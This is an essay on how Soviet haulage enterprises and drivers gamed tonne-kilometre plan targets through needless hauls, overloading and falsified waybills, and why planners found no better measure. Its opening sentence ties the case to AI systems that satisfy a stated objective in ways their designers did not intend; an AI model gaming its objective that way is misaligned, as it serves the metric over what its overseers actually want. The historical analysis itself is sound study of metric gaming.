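# Soviet trucking's tonne-kilometre targets as a case of metric gaming

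## How the Soviet state measured road haulage

The Soviet Union's economic plan included road haulage. State haulage enterprises carried freight for other organisations, and their superiors judged them partly by the tonne-kilometres they recorded. A haul's tonne-kilometres are the weight of its freight in tonnes multiplied by the distance travelled in kilometres. Longer or heavier hauls raised this figure whether or not anyone needed them. Economists use the case to show how pursuing a target can undermine the purpose it is meant to serve. It also interests researchers who study AI systems that satisfy a stated objective in ways their designers did not intend.

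### From Moscow to the depot

*Forging Success*, by the economic historian Harrison (2010), describes how the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set broad priorities, which planners turned into production quotas for each ministry and region. Ministries and local authorities then divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices.

According to the foreword to Nove (1985), *Teori för en möjlig socialism*, the Swedish edition of the economist Alec Nove's *The Economics of Feasible Socialism*, each enterprise reported its planned output and input needs for the next year before it received its targets. Higher bodies added up the reports until they reached Gosplan, the state planning committee, which tried to match supply with use for a couple of hundred key products and then broke the result down again. Enterprises expected Gosplan to demand more output from the same inputs,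 so some asked for more inputs than they needed, and Gosplan, suspecting this, cut the requests.

The lowest levels of trucking administration were in the fifteen republics. In *Проблемы использования экономических методов стимуляции труда*, a history of Belorussia's transport from 1943 to 1991, Timofeev (Тимофеев, 2011) shows that a ministry of motor transport oversaw the republic's haulage enterprises, except between 1957 and 1963, when a "main administration" under the republic's government replaced it.

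Vahrenkamp (2016), in *Coping with Shortage and Chaos*, distinguishes three kinds of Soviet fleet: trucks that a factory or farm kept for its own goods, hauliers that an industrial ministry ran for the enterprises under it, and public haulage enterprises that any organisation could hire. Planners preferred the public enterprises, whose cost per tonne-kilometre in 1956 was 28% below that of the factories' own fleets. Many factories still kept their own trucks because they could not rely on the public service to turn up.

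Managers had strong financial and career reasons to fulfil the plan. Harrison, drawing on Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet managers, reports that a factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200%. Other managers shared in the bonuses when the plan was met. Repeated failure could bring reprimands, reassignment and lasting damage to a career. The bonus figures are for factories, and a haulage director's bonus may have differed, but transport also had bonuses tied to the plan. Timofeev cites a decree of March 1943 that granted an enterprise a bonus if it exceeded its production plan on every indicator.

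On drivers' pay, Timofeev mentions piecework for whole brigades in 1964 and time rates with a bonus in the early 1980s, but gives no rate per tonne-kilometre. Some drivers therefore earned more when they had more work recorded, but it is unclear whether that work was measured in tonnes, trips or tonne-kilometres.

### The tonne-kilometre

One tonne-kilometre is one tonne of freight carried one kilometre. If an enterprise makes n loaded trips, with weights w (in tonnes) and distances d (in kilometres), its freight turnover is

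T = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

A tonne carried 100 km and 100 tonnes carried 1 km both come to 100. An empty truck scores nothing, however far it drives.

Planners had good reasons to use the tonne-kilometre, which combines loads of different weights carried over different distances, such as coal, bricks and bread, into one total. Tonnes alone would count a load carried across a street the same as one carried across a republic, while vehicle-kilometres alone would count trips made empty. Railway managers had met the same difficulty. Timofeev notes that in 1955 the Osipovichi locomotive depot in Belorussia replaced the locomotive-kilometre with the tonne-kilometre as its measure of how well crews worked.

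The unit also let planners work out what a target would require. *Транспорт и связь* ("Transport and Communications"), the transport chapter of the Soviet statistical yearbook with figures to 1968, reports that public haulage enterprises produced 23,300 tonne-kilometres per tonne of truck capacity in 1965, at a cost of 61 kopecks per ten tonne-kilometres. At those rates, another billion tonne-kilometres would have required about 43,000 tonnes of capacity, or some 8,600 five-tonne trucks, and 61 million roubles. The unit can also be used to compare the costs of different kinds of transport. Ten tonne-kilometres by rail cost 2.4 kopecks, about a twenty-fifth as much as by road.

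Tonne-kilometres are a flawed measure of output, and Soviet economists had the material to see this. *Railway Transport Economics and Planning*, a 1978 Soviet textbook issued in translation by the US government's JPRS in 1981, divides total Soviet freight turnover by the tonnes of goods the country produced. The result rose from 496 tonne-kilometres per tonne of product in 1960 to 703 in 1975, and the textbook connects this rise with transport's growing share in the price of goods. Tonne-kilometres were therefore partly a burden on the economy as a whole, which benefits when goods need less carrying, but haulage enterprises recorded them as an achievement.

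### How much the trucks carried

Soviet trucks did 143.1 billion tonne-kilometres of work in 1965. The same chapter of a later yearbook, with figures to 1981, repeats that number and gives 432.1 billion for 1980, or 7% of the 6,184.2 billion for all transport. Trucks carried 24.1 billion tonnes in 1980, against the railways' 3.7 billion, but their share of tonne-kilometres was small because their journeys were short, averaging 13.3 km in 1965 and about 18 km in 1980. In the textbook's figures for the mid-1970s, motor transport accounted for almost 55% of transport spending, while doing 6.5% of the freight work and more than 40% of the passenger work.

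The target is not the only possible cause of the longer average haul. The hard-surfaced road network grew from 271,000 km in 1960 to 456,000 km in 1968. Vahrenkamp adds that the railways closed many small freight stations in the 1950s and left trucks to fill the gaps.

The truck totals include the vehicles of all agencies and organisations, including collective farms, according to a footnote in the yearbook to 1968. Public haulage enterprises accounted for 50.2 billion tonne-kilometres in 1965, or 35% of the total. Roughly two-thirds of Soviet truck work was therefore done by fleets that belonged to other businesses, such as building or farming, and a tonne-kilometre target for haulage enterprises would not have governed it directly. The chapter in a yearbook with figures to 1987 lists only the public carriers, so its 1980 figure of 131.5 billion appears to clash with the 432.1 billion given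 for all trucks. Its total for all transport is nevertheless larger, at 6,480.5 billion, because it includes gas pipelines.

### Tonne-kilometres or roubles?

It is unclear whether haulage enterprises had a tonne-kilometre target. Nove treats the tonne-kilometre as the indicator for road haulage. Harrison, whose study covers 1943 to 1962, says that quotas in transport, as in industry and construction, were usually set in roubles at "fixed" plan prices. The evidence suggests that both kinds of target existed, at different levels and in different years.

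At the national level the physical target is plain. The five-year plan for 1946–1950, as the CIA's *Review of Soviet Motor Transport, 1924–1948* summarises it, called for the tonne-kilometres of motor transport to rise 185% above their 1940 level. (The later yearbook series shows a rise of about 126%.)

Timofeev writes that Belorussian haulage enterprises worked to "numerous" indicators before the mid-1960s, but he does not list them. He does report that in the 1950s some enterprises exceeded their plan indicators while in deep financial trouble, and others fell short of theirs while in good financial health. So success was not measured by profit. It could have been measured by tonne-kilometres, tonnes or gross revenue in roubles, since an enterprise can increase any of these while losing money.

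In October 1965 the Soviet leadership launched an economic reform, complaining in its resolution that plan targets steered enterprises "toward the achievement of quantitative results". The translation is from *Soviet Planning* by Kushnirsky, a former researcher at a Gosplan institute in Ukraine, who explains that in industry sales revenue replaced the gross value of output as the main measure. On paper, the change went further in Belorussian trucking, where two freight depots, in Minsk and Molodechno, moved to the new system in February 1966. Timofeev's list of what remained in the plan for freight enterprises that made the change consists of profit, payments to the state budget, the wage fund and the customers they were to serve, but not tonne-kilometres. All the republic's public haulage enterprises had moved by mid-1968, and the yearbook reports the same of nearly all such enterprises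 across the Soviet Union that year.

Physical targets remained after the reform, however. Timofeev credits Belorussian trucking with carrying 2 million tonnes above plan in the first half of 1968, which suggests that plans were still set in tonnes. The republic's railway had to meet all three of its tonne-kilometre, profit and cost targets before it could add to its incentive fund. The reform faded in the 1970s as ministries held on to their control.

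Tariffs linked rouble targets to tonne-kilometre targets. Haulage enterprises could not set their own prices. For example, Eesti NSV Teataja (1946), the official gazette of Soviet Estonia, published a government decree on uniform tariffs for truck haulage. Where a tariff charged by weight and distance, revenue rose with tonne-kilometres, so a rouble target encouraged much the same hauls as a tonne-kilometre target, provided that the customer paid the bill. Where it charged by the hour, as it did for some public trucks according to the yearbook, revenue was not tied to tonne-kilometres. A profit target created a different incentive, because the enterprise had to weigh the extra revenue from a longer route against the cost of the fuel.

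On the safest reading, tonne-kilometres were a real planning target for trucking, were probably among the indicators for many haulage enterprises before 1966, and lost formal weight afterwards, at least for a time. It remains unclear which indicator decided a haulage director's bonus in any given year, and how far Belorussian practice applied elsewhere.

### One trip, scored four ways

A truck that takes 5 tonnes of bricks 40 km to a building site and comes back empty scores 5 × 40 = 200 tonne-kilometres. It runs loaded for half the distance, close to the 50.8% for Soviet trucks as a whole in 1965. The table compares this trip with three ways of raising the score, all of which deliver the same 5 tonnes of bricks to the site.

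| What the driver does | Km driven | Tonne-km recorded | Tonne-km anyone needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route out, empty back | 80 | 200 | 200 |
| 60 km detour out, empty back by the direct route | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Direct route out, 5 unneeded tonnes back | 80 | 400 | 200 |
| Direct route out, empty back, but 60 km written down for the outward leg | 80 | 300 | 200 |

An enterprise can also improve its figures without any of this, by choosing work that scores well. A delivery of 5 tonnes over 5 km counts as 25 tonne-kilometres. Eight such deliveries match the brick run in distance and score, but workers must load and unload the truck eight times instead of once, which takes up more of the shift. Two tonnes of furniture carried 40 km count as only 80 tonne-kilometres, even if they fill the truck. A dispatcher who wants to meet the target will therefore send the truck to carry bricks.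 All the reported work is real and meets a customer's need, but customers with short hauls or light loads have to wait.

The detour and the unneeded return load are needless hauls, meaning real journeys, or parts of journeys, that can raise the recorded figure but serve no customer. At 30 litres per 100 km, the extra 20 km of the detour burn 6 litres of fuel. The detour raises the figure if the enterprise reports operating tonne-kilometres, which count the distance the truck actually travelled and give 300. Tariff tonne-kilometres count only the short approved route and give 200, with or without the detour. Soviet statisticians used both counts for the railways, and an enterprise that had to report in tariff tonne-kilometres had no reason to send its drivers the long way round.

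The return load scores 400 under either count. It is the more awkward case because planners badly wanted trucks to stop coming home empty, and 5 tonnes of goods that somebody at the destination needed would also score 400. A superior who sees only the total cannot tell whether the truck carried needed goods or rubble that nobody ordered.

False reporting needs no extra driving. According to Harrison, the Soviet word for it was *pripiski*, or "add-ons", meaning fictitious output entered in a report of plan fulfilment. It was a crime because state plans had the force of law. A driver who covers 40 km and writes down 60 has claimed fuel for 20 km that the truck never drove, and has to explain the 6 litres left over. Harrison points out that invented output in industry usually needed an accomplice, because a buyer who depended on the missing goods would notice at once. An invented distance is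 easier to hide because the building site still gets all its bricks. Its manager has no reason to complain unless the enterprise charges by the kilometre and the extra 20 km appear on the bill.

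## What haulage enterprises and drivers did to meet the target

The most detailed evidence comes from a bachelor's thesis on one truck depot in Soviet Estonia. *Eesti NSV autoveondus Jõgeva Autobaasi näitel (1952-91)* (Raevald 2017, University of Tartu) covers Motor Transport Depot No. 5 from its founding in 1952 to the collapse of the planned economy. The depot was the only public haulage enterprise in the rural Jõgeva district and had 223 vehicles at the start of 1961. Raevald worked mainly from the depot's archive and also interviewed Raivo Viik, who drove one of its taxis for many years.

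This depot's plan set targets for tonne-kilometres, profit, the share of distance that trucks ran loaded and the share of trucks fit for use. Raevald calls the tonne-kilometre target the most important. The depot had to meet it for each customer as well as in total. Much of the staff's income came from bonuses and extra payments, including rewards for beating the plan and for saving fuel and tyres.

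### Needless hauls

According to Raevald, the tonne-kilometre plan mattered so much that the depot did pointless work to meet it. Its trucks hauled gravel and sand from the pits to some possible storage site, where other trucks could collect it if anyone needed it. The source is the interview with Viik, who drove a taxi, not a dump truck, and was recalling events from at least 25 years earlier. Raevald tells the story in a passage on the 1960s but gives no exact date, tonnage or number of trips.

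Still, the depot was well placed to do this. Road building supplied 60% of its freight in 1960, and dump trucks carried 84% of its freight in 1962. Gravel that arrives early at a dump causes no immediate harm. The depot and the road builders also answered to the same ministry, so no outside buyer could object to the bill.

If such a heap of gravel lay on the way to the roadworks, hauling the gravel to the heap and later on to the roadworks came to no more tonne-kilometres than a direct haul. The depot had only moved some of next month's work into this month's report, though it had to load the gravel twice. If the heap lay in another direction, the extra distance was needless haulage.

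Raevald adds that Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* mentions the same scheme across the whole Soviet Union, and concludes that it was not rare. One taxi driver's memory and one general statement make it likely that the practice existed, but they are weak evidence for Raevald's conclusion.

There is no traceable first-hand account of a Soviet truck driver deliberately taking a longer route to run up tonne-kilometres, or of a truck carrying a load out and bringing the same load back. Both practices would have raised the total, and some drivers may have tried them. But a driver who could write down extra kilometres had little reason to drive them, since a detour used up fuel, working time and tyres. For decades, a lack of tyres and spare parts was the main reason that trucks at Depot No. 5 stood idle.

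### Heavy loads and light ones

Raevald writes that in the 1950s light loads counted against a depot because they lowered its recorded use of truck capacity. Heavy loads helped a depot meet its tonne-kilometre plan but wore the trucks out faster, and a depot that came closer to fulfilling the plan could end up with less profit.

Milk was the worst freight by this standard, since the tankers ran half-full along poor farm roads. A depot free to choose would have dropped it, but the ministry had set the volumes and the customers, so the dairies got their trucks whether or not milk helped the plan. Depot No. 5 went from 4 milk trucks in 1961 to 32 in 1966. In 1967 it lost 43,100 roubles on milk and on powdered ash for the fields, and covered the loss from a profit of 98,400 roubles on its other hauls. In this district, at least, there is little sign that the target made customers with light loads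 wait.

Customers elsewhere did wait, although the reason is less clear. In June 1986 the newspaper *Selskaya Zhizn* printed an article by I. Zveryev, the head of a farm transport association in Saratov province with almost 5,000 trucks (translated in JPRS's *USSR Report Transportation*, 1986). Zveryev admitted that the association received frequent complaints about held-up shipments despite its "quite good indicators", but did not blame the tonne-kilometre for this mismatch.

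According to Raevald, drivers overloaded their trucks at nearly every opportunity because it earned them more, often carrying twice what the manufacturer allowed. A ZIL truck rated at 5 tonnes would carry 10. The depot strengthened the frames of new trucks and added springs so that they could bear the extra weight.

### False reporting

Overloading led drivers to falsify their paperwork. A driver could not write 10 tonnes on the waybill of a 5-tonne truck, so he wrote 5 and made up the difference by recording trips that never took place. Inspectors sometimes reprimanded drivers and managers for this, but Raevald describes the practice as an open secret, common well beyond this depot. Managers even welcomed it because it made the plan easier to meet, and their superiors could then report success too. Raevald gives no source for this passage, so it is a general account by a historian rather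 than a documented case.

The reported tonne-kilometres may have been correct even though some of the trips were invented. Ten tonnes carried 20 km in one trip come to 200 tonne-kilometres, and so do two trips with 5 tonnes each. If the invented trips only covered the extra weight, the customer received every tonne on the waybill, and only the number of journeys and the fuel use were false. At 30 litres per 100 km, two round trips would have entitled the driver to 24 litres, while the single real one burned 12 and a little more for the heavier load. Raevald mentions "huge" fuel surpluses as a result. The state got its gravel with less petrol than it had allowed for, but the overloading broke trucks and probably damaged roads.

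*Pripiski* in the strict sense went further, because the reported output did not exist. Harrison (2016), in *Pripiski (plan fraud)*, points out that the legal victim was the state, which owned the enterprise, but customers left short of goods felt the loss. Recording a freight trip when no freight was carried would count as *pripiski*, while a trip recorded to hide an overload is harder to classify because the freight existed.

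Harrison ranks the common methods by their risk of exposure. The safest was secretly running down stocks to meet the plan, the only method that needed no help from outsiders. Haulage enterprises could not use it because tonne-kilometres cannot be stored. The next safest was reporting unfinished work as finished, which required the buyer to sign for goods that had not yet arrived. Buyers agreed because they needed the seller's goodwill and feared worse treatment later.

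To add invented trips to a waybill, a driver needed the sender and receiver to keep quiet. On the scheduled "centralised" hauls that Estonia introduced from 1955, the sender loaded the truck, the receiver unloaded it and the driver acted as forwarding agent. Both sender and receiver could see how often the truck came, and anyone who signed for a trip that had not happened became a party to the fraud. They could more easily justify going along with an overload, since all the freight had arrived. A driver who invented a distance needed even less cooperation from them.

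Harrison's evidence on *pripiski* comes from archival records of 59 trials, which convicted 163 people between 1943 and 1947, and of 88 Communist Party investigations of 454 members between 1943 and 1962. Officials had selected these as typical examples to inform Party leaders, so the cases show how the fraud worked but not what share of enterprises committed it. His examples come from industry, construction, farming and trade, and none are from trucking.

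The clearest account of a truck driver inventing a distance is fictional. In the Soviet film *Porozhniy reys* ("Empty Run"), made in the early 1960s from a story by Sergei Antonov, a young journalist goes to a Siberian logging enterprise to write in praise of its star driver, Khromov. According to the plot summary on the film site Nuxt Movies, Khromov takes a short route known only to him, enters a different distance on his papers and drains off the spare petrol by the roadside. The journalist then uncovers another fraud, which involves the director, and realises that he has material for a trial. Antonov and the film-makers evidently expected audiences to understand the trick, but a film cannot show how many drivers used it.

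Khromov got rid of the petrol that would have given him away, but a driver could also sell it. *The underground market for gasoline in the USSR* (Alexeev, 1988) is about this illegal trade. Drivers who could sell petrol had a reason to overstate distances even where no plan rewarded it, so a false distance does not by itself prove that anyone was trying to meet a tonne-kilometre target.

Spare fuel does not prove that a driver recorded a false distance. In December 1962 the Estonian ministry cut the fuel allowance by 20% on three main roads in the Jõgeva district because their surface had improved. Before the cut, drivers on those roads may have saved petrol while keeping accurate records, and the depot paid them bonuses for saving it.

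Odometer readings were not a reliable check on the distance driven. Raevald cites a popular history of Estonian haulage by Martin Klesment and Jaak Valge, according to which most trucks passed their expected working life of about 250,000 km, some with the help of wound odometers. Moscow's taxi drivers used a cruder method, according to a Time magazine article on Soviet daily life. They hid the car in a courtyard, jacked up the back wheels and let the engine run for hours, then claimed petrol for cruising without a fare. This is a journalist's report, and taxi work was not measured in tonne-kilometres, but it shows state drivers inventing distance to get fuel.

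This makes official praise from the 1980s hard to interpret. In a December 1982 trade-journal interview, translated in JPRS's *USSR Report Transportation* (1983), the Russian republic's minister of motor transport, Yevgeniy Trubitsyn, listed the achievements of "socialist competition", the contests in which workers tried to beat their quotas. He named a driver, A. S. Malanin, who had completed the five-year plan for 1981–85 in less than two years. An easy quota, extraordinarily hard work, ten-tonne loads in a five-tonne truck or invented trips could each explain this. Nothing in the interview suggests that Malanin cheated, but a minister who saw only the totals could not have ruled it out.

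A few months later, a group of senior Moscow truck drivers wrote to *Pravda* to denounce their colleagues. *Russian spoilsports grass on drivers* (1983), a second-hand report of the letter in the British trade magazine *Commercial Motor*, lists drivers who were drunk for much of the day, hired out state trucks for private jobs, took their wives shopping or slept. It does not mention false distances, petrol or tonne-kilometres, so it is not evidence of padded figures. Some of these drivers must have accounted for the missing hours somehow, and an invented trip was one way. The letter also complains of drivers who spent their time looking for spare parts that they knew did not exist, which suggests a simpler way.

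### Other reasons for wasted journeys

Much of the waste in Soviet trucking had nothing to do with the target, though some of it would have looked like gaming to officials higher up. Bad roads are the best-documented cause. The Jõgeva district had 3 km of asphalt in 1953, and the depot reported that road conditions kept 14% of its fleet out of action in April 1955. A generation later, P. P. Kobaev, an economist at a research institute of the Russian republic's Gosplan, published similar findings (translated in JPRS's *USSR Report Transportation*, 1982). He found that in regions with few roads, the average working truck stood idle for 40 days a year, and that trucks driving across fields to avoid impassable stretches destroyed 10 to 15% of the hay crop. Drivers had no choice but to make these detours, which lengthened their journeys.

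Drivers also lacked good maps. Raevald notes that accurate ones were for official use only, and that the road maps on public sale were probably wrong on purpose. His grandfather, a driver, relied on a map from about 1930 because it was much more accurate than those printed decades later. Some drivers must have taken long routes by mistake because of these maps.

Other long hauls came from a different faulty incentive. Farms had to pay to deliver their produce to storage depots, so the organisations running the depots had no reason to build them nearby. Kobaev writes that farms had to carry produce 100 to 150 km as a result. Those trips would have added many tonne-kilometres, although neither the farm nor the driver had sought the extra distance.

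Some haulage that looks like an attempt to inflate tonne-kilometres may have had another cause. In May 1986 a correspondent of the newspaper *Izvestiya* reported that about half a million cubic metres of stone left Yaroslavl province every year while the same amount came in. The correspondent blamed divided control of the province's quarries, which belonged to many different ministries. These ministries sent the stone to their own projects and gave local road builders only what they chose to spare. The article does not mention how much of the stone went by truck.

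Empty running was the one kind of waste that the target discouraged. Yet the trucks of Depot No. 5 ran loaded for only 59% of their distance in 1952 and 54% in 1965, and nearly always came back empty. The Swedish magazine Svensk Tidskrift gave 53.3% for Soviet trucks in 1963 and attributed this to each district managing its trucks separately. Trubitsyn conceded in 1982 that the problem remained. If hauliers had been free to invent return loads on a large scale, these percentages should have been higher, unless the hauliers invented only as many as an inspector would believe.

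The fleets that factories, builders and farms kept for themselves are part of the explanation. Their owners wanted trucks on hand and cared less about filling them. Hiring was no easy alternative. A collective-farm construction office in Jõgeva complained in its report for 1962 that hired transport had proved "very costly" when 4 of its 11 trucks sat on blocks for three months without tyres. In Saratov province in 1986, Zveryev counted 28,000 trucks spread across more than 1,340 farm-sector organisations, most of which had between 10 and 25 each and held on to them "just to be on the safe side". Timekeepers at a brick plant there found that half the trucks from these organisations left without a load and that the trucks often stood idle for three or four hours. Zveryev wanted a central dispatching service to take over the spare trucks, so he had an interest in showing that their owners used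 them badly, but the brick-plant figure comes from an actual count.

Private use also wasted journeys. The Ukrainian satirical magazine *Perets* (1960) mocked a dispatcher in Kyiv who took his factory's three-tonne truck to the beach, claiming to be picking up parts. The managers of Depot No. 5 disliked letting drivers keep trucks at home overnight because it made private jobs after work easier, but in 1985 drivers were keeping 19 trucks at home. Such side work was common in every trade. Gaddy (1991), in *The Labor Market and the Second Economy in the Soviet Union*, cites an estimate, based on a survey of emigrants, that unofficial work took up about 11.5% of urban adults' working hours in the late 1970s. Drivers who used state trucks this way did drive the distance, but for cash or convenience rather than for the errand on the waybill.

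### How far the figures were inflated

There is no traceable estimate of how much needless hauls and false entries added to Soviet trucking's tonne-kilometres. The closest is Raevald's rough check of Estonian statistics. A trade journal claimed in 1958 that the republic's public hauliers had increased their freight 19-fold in tonnes and 16-fold in tonne-kilometres between 1950 and 1957. Raevald compared this with the ministry's truck fleet, which grew from 1,063 in 1950 to 8,613 at the start of 1966, while the load of a standard truck rose from 3 tonnes to 4. Capacity therefore grew about 11-fold in sixteen years, and Raevald finds it hard to believe that freight had grown 19-fold even by 1966.

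The size of the gap does not show how much enterprises cheated, because dump trucks replaced flatbeds that men had to unload by hand, so each tonne of capacity could do more trips in a day. Overloading would have raised the true figure further. The ministry's own papers also show tonne-kilometres growing only about fourfold between 1950 and 1955, so the journal may have counted differently. If the journal's numbers are right, the average haul became about a sixth shorter. It would have become longer if enterprises had mainly been inflating their distances.

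In 1956 Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating", under which managers exaggerated by about the same proportion every year, so growth rates were right even though totals were too high. Stephen Shenfield argued in 1983 that fraud would instead rise when plans became harder to meet and fall when they eased. Harrison's count of Party investigations supports Shenfield. The cases came in waves, and the sums involved rose and fell with the number of offences, which suggests that the amount of cheating varied, not just enforcement. If hauliers behaved like the managers investigated, a year-on-year jump in reported tonne-kilometres may partly reflect more cheating under a harder plan.

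## Why planners could not find a better measure

Soviet officials knew that plan targets led to waste, and over the decades they tried many different ones. In *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958), Nove treated the choice of target as a problem in its own right. A success indicator was the measure superiors used to judge whether an enterprise had fulfilled its plan. In *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983), he used road haulage as an example and argued that no choice of indicator would have solved the problem.

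### A total instead of a list of jobs

Nove puts the number of distinct Soviet products at about 12 million and the number of items in the plans at about 48,000, so the average item lumped together 250 products. A fully detailed haulage plan would have to specify what each of an enterprise's hundreds of trucks should carry every day and where. Ministries could not handle that much information, so they sent each enterprise a total, and the enterprise chose the jobs that made it up.

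Nove writes that tonne-kilometres "incite transport undertakings to carry heavy goods over long distances". He is describing how undertakings favoured some real jobs over others. The passage does not mention trucks driving in circles or trips that never took place, although Raevald attributes a version of the gravel-hauling story to another of Nove's books.

National figures give little support to the claim about long distances, at least before 1960. *Basic Series on Soviet Transportation* (Novak and Hunter, 1959) puts the average truck haul at 10.4 km in 1940 and 11.6 km in 1960, while tonnage rose almost tenfold. Nearly all the growth in tonne-kilometres therefore came from more freight. But these figures cover every fleet, so they could hide a change at the public haulage enterprises.

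Nove traced the problem to a contradiction in planning. Managers had a duty to obey the plan because it supposedly expressed what society needed, yet planners could not know in detail what any customer needed. An order for 200,000 pairs of shoes is easy to enforce, but it is harder to enforce an order for good shoes that fit, or an order to deliver what customers need when they need it.

Nove allows two exceptions. One is the arms industry, where the state is the customer and can insist on getting what it wants. The other is goods that are all alike, and his best example is electricity. A hundred kilowatt-hours are the same to every user, but 100 tonne-kilometres may be bricks taken to a building site or gravel taken to a heap.

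### Less transport is better

More tonne-kilometres can be a cost to the economy even though haulage enterprises record them as output. Nove argues that output targets for any intermediate good or service, meaning one that other producers use up in making something else, unavoidably encourage waste. He cites Selkhoztekhnika, which supplied farms with machinery and charged them for transport, delivery and assembly even when the farms had fetched the parts in their own vehicles and assembled them themselves.

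Electricity is also an intermediate good, since factories use it to make other things, so having a clear unit does not remove this difficulty. But a truck can carry gravel that nobody has asked for, whereas a power station can deliver only as much current as its users draw.

The American transport economist Williams (1959) reports in *Factors Affecting Soviet Railroad Traffic* that Soviet planners regarded transport as something of a necessary evil and tried to keep it to a minimum. Yet their plans rewarded haulage enterprises for providing more of it.

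### Other measures, same jobs

Suppose an enterprise has to decide how to use a five-tonne truck for a day. The truck can carry gravel to a nearby road, furniture to a town, or bricks to a building site from either of two brickworks, and it returns empty from every trip. In this invented example, customers pay 40 kopecks per tonne plus 5 kopecks per tonne-kilometre, and the truck costs 10 roubles a day plus 5 kopecks per kilometre driven.

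| The day's work | Tonnes | Truck-km | Tonne-km | Revenue (roubles) | Profit (roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel, 5 km, eight trips with 5 t | 40 | 80 | 200 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Bricks from 40 km away, two trips with 5 t | 10 | 160 | 400 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| Bricks from 100 km away, one trip with 5 t | 5 | 200 | 500 | 27.0 | 7.0 |
| Furniture, 40 km, two trips with 2 t | 4 | 160 | 160 | 9.6 | −8.4 |

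Fetching bricks from the brickworks 100 km away scores highest on tonne-kilometres. But it is wasteful, because the nearer brickworks sells the same bricks, and the site gets half as many in a day.

A target in tonnes favours heavy cargo such as gravel and gives the enterprise a reason to avoid long hauls even when customers need them. It can also lead to double counting. Williams (1962) notes in *Soviet Railroad Traffic* that freight sent by rail, then water, then rail again may have been counted twice in the railways' tonnage.

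Truck-kilometres favour the distant brickworks. They are the only measure on which furniture scores as well as the nearby bricks, but only because they don't include the load. A truck driven 200 km empty would therefore match the best score in the table.

A revenue target would also favour the distant brickworks, which brings in one rouble more because the customer pays for distance. The target would discourage a haul that nobody was willing to pay for, but Soviet customers often cared little about freight charges.

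Profit comes closer to what the economy needs, since it counts the cost of driving. Here it favours the gravel, but it still ranks the distant brickworks above the near one, and a manager who cared only about profit would refuse the furniture. Furniture would have to be charged at two and a half times the tariff to earn as much as the nearby bricks, and the enterprise could not change the tariff. Under a profit target, the officials who set prices therefore need the detailed knowledge that the planners lacked. Nove adds that profit is a misleading guide where customers have no alternative. He points out that a city's buses show better financial results when they are packed. Similarly, a haulage enterprise without competitors could improve its profit by making customers wait until it had a full load.

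Ministries often set several targets at once, and these could conflict. According to Nove, enterprises at various times had to meet targets for wages, profit, labour productivity, fuel savings, lower costs, deliveries and even cuts in office staff, as well as output. When a ministry changed an output plan halfway through the year, it did not adjust the plans for finance and labour to match. Managers called an output target without the supplies to meet it *vozdushny val*, "gross output of air".

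Even targets that do not conflict can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the enterprise in the table has ten truck-days and must reach both 3,500 tonne-kilometres and 200 tonnes. No mix of gravel and nearby bricks meets both targets. Seven days of nearby bricks and three of gravel, for example, come to 3,400 tonne-kilometres and 190 tonnes, which misses both. Five days of gravel and five of distant bricks come to 3,500 tonne-kilometres and 225 tonnes, with a profit of 95 roubles. The enterprise has then met its plan, but it has delivered 25 tonnes of bricks to the site in five days when it could have delivered 50, and it has not moved the furniture.

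The ministry could add targets for furniture and for bricks from the nearer works. Estonia's ministry did something similar for the dairies that the Jõgeva depot served. But the ministry would need to know about each job it set a target for, and covering every job would require a daily list of loads and destinations, which Nove thought no centre could draw up.

### The 1965 reform

The economic reform of 1965 tried to use fewer and better measures, and it replaced gross output with sales as the main measure in industry. *On Improving Industrial Management* (Kosygin, 1965), the Soviet premier's programme for the reform, also called for more weight on profitability and quality. Kushnirsky explains that gross output was dropped partly because it included unfinished goods, so a factory could meet its plan by piling up half-made products, whereas sales counted only what buyers had accepted. Haulage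 enterprises had almost no equivalent of half-made products, so for them the important change was the move towards profit.

The first results looked good. Timofeev reports that four Belorussian transport enterprises, including the two freight depots that had led the change, made 325,300 roubles more profit than planned in their first three months. Average pay at the freight depots rose by 5 to 14%. In 1967, as more enterprises moved to the new system, the republic's truck fleet grew by 6.7%, the tonne-kilometres of its public haulage enterprises by 11.9% and their profit by 90%. Timofeev also reports less empty running at the large enterprises that had switched in 1966, which would help to explain why freight work grew faster than the fleet. Enterprises could also have raised profit by choosing better-paying loads, and the totals do not separate this effect from that of less empty running.

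Customers were still waiting in October 1968, when up to 50,000 tonnes of finished industrial goods lay at Belorussian railway stations on any given day because trucks had not collected them. Earlier that year, the same haulage enterprises had beaten their plans for both tonnage and profit. The profit target may have led them to neglect awkward loads, but a shortage of trucks would have had the same effect. Timofeev writes that between 1957 and 1959 Belorussian haulage offices were already sending their trucks first to the most profitable freight, and that this helped preserve the small fleets that the government wanted to merge.

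The government went back to issuing orders. In January 1968 the republic made haulage enterprises and their customers more heavily liable for late deliveries and unfulfilled haulage plans, and in August a decree from Moscow demanded better use of trucks. Kushnirsky judges that the reform failed, and points out that its makers wanted both to give enterprises more freedom and to strengthen central management. Nove notes that a 1965 decree also mentioned letting customers choose their suppliers, but the authorities never put this into practice. A factory with a poor haulier therefore could not threaten to go elsewhere, and that threat is what makes profit a useful guide in a competitive market. In the second half of the 1980s, Belorussian transport enterprises experimented with self-financing, which required them to cover their costs from their own earnings and again made financial results the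 main test.

### The railways' two counts

Soviet railways had a measure that excluded detours, tariff tonne-kilometres, which statisticians calculated from the waybills. When a station agent accepted freight, Williams explains, he looked up the shortest approved route in a handbook and wrote its length on the waybill. Stamps from the junctions along the route made it hard to enter a false distance. Operating tonne-kilometres, which included any detours, came from the engine drivers' trip reports. Soviet administrators commonly regarded the excess of the operating figure over the tariff figure as "wasteful" transport and tried hard to reduce it.

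Novak and Hunter's series show how large the excess was:

| Year | Tariff tonne-km (billions) | Operating tonne-km (billions) | Excess | Average haul (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 2.2% | 598 |
| 1931 | 152.1 | 164.0 | 7.8% | 589 |
| 1940 | 415.0 | 432.5 | 4.2% | 700 |
| 1945 | 314.0 | 348.8 | 11.1% | 794 |
| 1950 | 602.3 | 613.7 | 1.9% | 722 |
| 1960 | 1,504.3 | 1,536.4 | 2.1% | 799 |

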